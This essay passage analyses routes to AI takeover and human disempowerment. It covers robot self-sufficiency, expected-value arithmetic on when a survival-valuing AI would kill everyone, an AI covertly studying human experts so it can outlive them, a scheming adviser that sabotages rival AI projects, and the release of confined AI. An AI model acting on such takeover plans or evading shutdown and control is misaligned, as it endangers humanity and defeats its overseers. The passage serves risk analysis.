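Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong.

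Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. An AI might also learn very efficiently, doing a new task badly at first and improving by trial and error. The first reply seems stronger, since trial and error in a chip factory could take years while the AI's existing chips were wearing out. In Lee's example, the experts vanish without warning, but an AI that planned to outlive them could first spend years watching them work and asking them questions. If it was their assistant, they would have no reason to find this strange.

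They also disagree about how profitable automating chip factories would be. Lee doubts that a factory would make chips much faster without people, in which case its owner would save only on salaries. Cotra expects the profit to come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and other countries lack enough trained workers to expand production quickly. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects that the shortage is of rare expertise, which is harder to automate than routine labour.

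The profit motive is less likely to lead companies to automate the last few tasks. Lee expects them to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which stows items in warehouses, already works roughly like this. According to Rivière and Denain, it calls for a person when it can't handle something. This makes good business sense, but it leaves the machines dependent on people. If making chips required 1,000 tasks and machines could do 99% of them, ten would remain, and without people production would stop if any of those was essential. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks together, as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

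### Routes that need fewer robots

An AI might not need to build a humanoid workforce. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which might run its computations using common elements such as carbon. Bacteria can copy themselves within hours from simple materials, but this doesn't show that anyone could design something similar that does an AI's thinking. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way but thinks it could take decades. Cotra says it's hard to put a very low probability on this route. It is also hard to find any evidence of how long it would take.

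The AI could also keep some people as workers. Lee agrees that an AI could run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them, a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs that need people are spread around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there.

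Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how the number of people it needs falls, because a takeover becomes easier to imagine once a few thousand coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Lee's prediction is less reassuring by this measure. If 30 million people were necessary today and machines took over 99% of their work, 300,000 people, fewer than live in many cities, could do the rest, even though self-sufficiency might still be decades away.

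Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly and they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands remained poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If other kinds of robot improved but few humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the rate of production and the share of work that machines do in chip factories and power stations. She would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The results of late 2026 rule out stagnation for now, but they include almost nothing about cost or repairs, so Lee has little reason to change his view yet.

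### Which outcomes depend on it

An AI that wants to keep running has to become self-sufficient, or very nearly so, before it kills everyone. It would also have reason to avoid causing civilisation to collapse, because it would lose the power stations and chip factories. It might prepare for a collapse by protecting a region with its own industry and workers, but this would be a large project.

An AI that is indifferent to its own survival needs much less, because it only has to last until it achieves its aim. A person might have set it to destroy humanity, or it might have a goal that it can complete before the electricity fails. An AI could also kill everyone because it wrongly believed it was self-sufficient. Mythos 5 tended to reach whatever conclusion would let it finish its task. If an AI assessing its own supply chain had the same tendency, it could destroy both humanity and itself.

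An AI would not need to be self-sufficient if it could keep people working for it. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. This dependence would give people some power, since they could refuse to maintain the machines. But they would have to know that the AI was in charge, agree to act together, and accept going without whatever the same machines provided for them. Their loss of control might not be permanent while such a strike remained possible, but a strike would no longer work once the AI could replace them.

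Whether an AI cares about surviving affects when it would act. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone now, but only a 5% chance of keeping itself running afterwards. If it cares about surviving, its chance of success is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$. If it waits for better robots, its chance of surviving without people might rise to 80%, but with a 50% risk that people replace it first. Its chance of success would then be $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 36\%$, so it should wait. An AI that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards has a 90% chance of success now and a 45% chance later, so it should attack immediately.

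The need for upkeep can therefore delay extinction by an AI that values its future, perhaps by ten years on Cotra's forecast or fifty on Lee's. It doesn't delay a takeover that leaves people alive, and Cotra warns against waiting for AI to become self-sufficient before putting controls in place. She also suggests looking for early attempts at self-sufficiency, since an AI trying to take over soon would also try to reduce its dependence on people. Such attempts might be hard to recognise, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate the same work.

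The constraint offers even less protection against smaller catastrophes. If Cotra's guess means 50 million people, that is about 0.6% of humanity. The real number should be higher, because those workers need things such as food and medicine from other people. Still, an AI could do terrible damage in most of the world without endangering its own supplies. It would have a reason to protect chip engineers in Taiwan, but much less reason to protect farmers in a country that supplied nothing it needed.

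## Harm from authority that people hand over

People give software authority because they expect to benefit, as the governments in *AI 2027* do when they let AIs plan their factories. An AI that gained enough authority this way wouldn't have to escape or recruit anyone to pose an existential threat. It might not even need a plan, whereas an AI that hides copies of itself or waits for better robots has a plan that people obstruct.

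### Reasons to set an AI free

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) argues that keeping a dangerous AI in a closed computer system and limiting what it can do, as some have proposed, works only if everyone who has such an AI wants to keep it confined. In that paper and later work, he gives five reasons why someone might let one out: competition, crime, principle, confidence and desperation.

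A company that lets an AI run its business may make decisions faster and spend less, and its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. Sotala expects established companies to be cautious because a malfunction could cost them so much, which gives startups a chance to overtake them by accepting the risk. Large losses don't necessarily stop people from relying on automation. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, and financial companies continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums.

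Armies face similar pressure when they have to act quickly. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on missile-defence systems whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a more extreme example, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which was meant to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Historians usually describe it as semi-automatic, because officers in a bunker would still have had to approve the launch. Even so, it shows how much authority a government that fears reacting too late will give a machine.

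Criminals or terrorists might remove an AI's restrictions on hurting people so that it could help them rob or attack others. They would be less likely to give it full independence, because they would usually want it to keep obeying them. Someone acting on principle might give it that independence. Some philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and a designer who came to see an AI as something like a child might think it wrong to confine it.

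Confidence is probably the most common of the five reasons, because companies already release AI models when they judge them safe enough. Developers may believe, perhaps correctly, that the AI is too weak to be dangerous or that it shares their values.

Sotala takes the case of desperation from the economist James Miller. Suppose a leader who is losing a war has a 2% chance of surviving it, and believes that releasing an untested AI would raise this to 10%, but with a 90% chance that the AI kills everyone. If the leader cares only about surviving, releasing the AI is the better choice, despite the risk to the rest of humanity.

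Releasing an AI doesn't necessarily give it power. If a sympathetic engineer released one onto the internet, it would start out as an ordinary agent and have to find its own money and computers. A company that put an AI in charge would give it the use of the company's staff, bank account and legal standing, which are some of the things an escaped AI would find hardest to get.

### The adviser that nobody overrules

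An AI could also gain authority while it remained confined. Sotala imagines an AI whose official role is only to advise a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted in 2011 that officials follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result. Doing whatever an AI recommends would protect them from blame even better.

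Deferring to such an adviser can be reasonable. Suppose a manager chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, the AI does so 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 10.8% of cases. The AI is right in 9.9% of all cases and the manager in 0.9%, so a manager who overrules the AI is wrong eleven times out of twelve. A manager who knows this will approve everything the AI recommends, so requiring the manager's approval won't protect anyone from the AI's mistakes.

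Overruling the AI could improve a decision only if the manager knew something the AI didn't. Such knowledge becomes harder to get as the AI takes over the work through which managers used to learn the business. The AI's good record on everyday decisions is also weaker evidence that it will be right about an unusual one, such as whether to give it control of the company's security.

In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI that advises Google on strategy nudges the company into increasingly questionable actions that increase its power. The AI also writes code that people find hard to understand, and this code quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects until Google dominates the world. This adviser is clearly scheming, but a company could also do a great deal of harm with an AI adviser that had no aims of its own, if the AI recommended whatever was most profitable and nobody checked what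 other effects its recommendations would have.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because none of the three has ever been able to function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

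- *The economy.* Companies have to pay people to work, and people spend their wages on things they want. If AIs did the work more cheaply, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what they wanted.
- *The state.* Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AIs as officials and soldiers, would have less reason to give its citizens a say.
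- *Culture.* People have always made and passed on stories, beliefs and customs. AI-generated material could spread because it held people's attention, even if it was bad for them.

A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending could lose most of its income in a general strike, so it has to take strikers seriously. If AI companies provided 95% of its revenue, a strike would cost it at most 5%. Soldiers have also helped bring down governments by refusing to fire on crowds, and obedient machines wouldn't refuse.

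None of this requires an AI to want power. An AI that manages a warehouse might replace the workers because its owner asked it to reduce costs, and another might write a popular television series because a studio asked for one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish harms caused by misuse, by AIs that pursue the wrong goals, and by the way AI changes social systems. They note that the last kind doesn't require any single AI to behave badly. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* warns that people could lose power or die out even if developers prevent AIs from scheming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible outcome, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities.

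Competition could shift authority to AIs even if many people refused to hand it over. Suppose companies with human managers hold half of a market and grow by 3% a year, while companies with AI managers hold the other half and grow by 8%. After 30 years, the companies with human managers would have about 19% of the market, even if none of them had switched to AI managers. A government could prevent this with a tax that removed the advantage of using AI managers, but it might hesitate if other countries had no such tax.

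This route requires much less strategy from AI than a secret takeover, but much broader ability. AIs would have to replace people in most of the work that gives people bargaining power, including physical work, so a single crucial capability, such as skill at hacking, wouldn't be enough. If only humans could do an essential job, the people who did it could threaten to stop. If Lee is right that robots will take decades to replace the last workers, people would keep some of this power until then, though perhaps only those in essential jobs that robots couldn't yet do.

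### Whether people would notice and resist

The obvious objection is that people would notice the problem and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, extends this objection to gradual scenarios in general. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would hold it back, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He makes the same criticism of a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

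Jedlička points out that people respond to what they believe a technology will do. Bank customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike, riot or vote for a ban long before it did. He thinks major social conflict is possible, so he doesn't conclude that the future will be safe. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI.

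Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could use the state and public opinion to protect their place in the economy, and that these institutions now act as checks on one another. But they argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and culture. That influence would help the companies replace still more people, and could cause the checks to fail together.

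This is a good reason not to rely on resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. The outcome depends largely on when people resist. They have the most bargaining power early, when AI has replaced few of them, but its benefits are then easier to see than its danger. By the time the danger was obvious to everyone, a strike might no longer hurt anyone powerful.

Countries that live on oil provide a rough test of whether a state stops listening to people whose taxes it doesn't need. Many oil states have been unaccountable to their citizens, which fits the argument. Norway has remained a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so it may matter a great deal which comes first. But even Norway still needs its citizens' work. Pensioners are another partial counterexample. They don't work, but they have a lot of influence in many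 democracies because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. Neither reason would automatically disappear if AI replaced all workers, but the vote would have to survive without the economic power that has usually supported it.

This would be an existential outcome only if people also couldn't reverse it. Nielsen doubts that we could just turn off an AI on which society depended, and asks whether we could turn off Facebook or X if they were bad for us. Governments can block such platforms, as Brazil did with X for more than a month in 2024, until the company complied with court orders. But Brazil could manage well without X. A country whose hospitals, payments and food deliveries all depended on AI would do itself far more damage by switching it off, and would probably have to spend years rebuilding human skills first. That would make reversal difficult,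 but not necessarily impossible. Unless AIs or their owners also acquire the means to put down a revolt, permanence is the weakest part of the argument for gradual disempowerment.

### When people supply the plan

Carlsmith's three conditions for a dangerous AI include agentic planning and strategic awareness, but an AI can be dangerous without either if the people using it have both. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. Its makers chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack. An intelligence agency might one day have an AI that was superb at hacking and propaganda but never acted without instructions. The agency's staff could decide which governments to infiltrate, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and leave the technical work to the AI.

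The people and the AI together still meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, but it matters in practice which of them does the planning. Human plotters have to communicate with the AI and with one another, they can direct only a limited number of systems at once, and the police have long experience of investigating people. On the other hand, training an AI to be honest with its users wouldn't help if the users were the plotters.

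AI could also remove a traditional protection against tyranny. A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. If AIs did their work, a handful of people might be able to seize and keep control of a country. A worldwide regime of this kind that never ended would count as permanent disempowerment, even with a few humans in charge.

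Nielsen goes further and argues that the fundamental issue is the power a superintelligence provides, whoever uses it, rather than whether it gets out of control. He worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one, but a superintelligence that sped up research might find it, and could then explain it to people who would never have found it themselves.

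Nielsen's main example of such people is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed people but came nowhere near its aim. This suggests that the cult had enough money and motivation but lacked competence, which an AI might supply. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, but Nielsen cites work in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

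Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will cope, as they have with most new technologies, by controlling dangerous equipment and using AI for defence. He expects this to work in the short term but to fail if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Whether he is right depends on how much easier attack is than defence, which nobody can yet measure. His argument is also more convincing for catastrophe than for extinction. A cult that released a terrible disease would still have to reach isolated communities, and it might not have an AI that would or could kill the survivors.

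He is right that finding a rogue AI implausible is no reason to dismiss the whole danger. But whether people can control the AI still matters more than he allows. Most people don't want to end the world, so an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous mainly in the wrong hands, while one that pursued its own goals could be dangerous no matter who had it.

### Work and authority in 2026

People have already handed AI a lot of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a popular misreading of this figure as a share of engineers rather than of code. People at the company still set the goals and review the results.

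Anthropic says its employees take on more responsibility as they gain experience. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. Later they get a goal and choose their own approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much of this responsibility it has, because an AI could write every line while people made all the important decisions.

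Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous or too harsh. Still, such a large rise in six months suggests that Claude now often chooses how to reach a goal as well as doing the work.

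Outsiders have been able to check some of this. METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, mainly by helping human researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on much of the assessment.

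This is a lot of delegated work but much less delegated authority. Anthropic's staff can reject Claude's code, cancel its projects or replace it with another model. But authority can shift without a formal decision. If an engineer who used to review five changes a day now receives 50, they have less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day and may start approving most of them on trust.

Anthropic has also proposed measuring how well people oversee its agents. The results could be hard to interpret, because people might intervene less often either because the agents had improved or because reviewers had stopped checking. The outcome of disagreements between people and the AI is a better sign of who has authority. An AI is still an assistant if people sometimes overrule it and the company carries on as usual. If they never overrule it, or couldn't without ruining the company, it already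 has much of the authority, whatever its official role.

The total-control requirement doesn't fit these routes well. In gradual disempowerment, AIs end up running most of society although none of them set out to, and a dictator's obedient AIs control people only on the dictator's behalf. Proving that no AI would ever plot against people would therefore remove only part of the danger. Better confinement can't stop an owner who wants to release an AI. An AI that always accepts shutdown is still dangerous if the people who can shut it down depend on it too much to do so, or are using it to do the harm.
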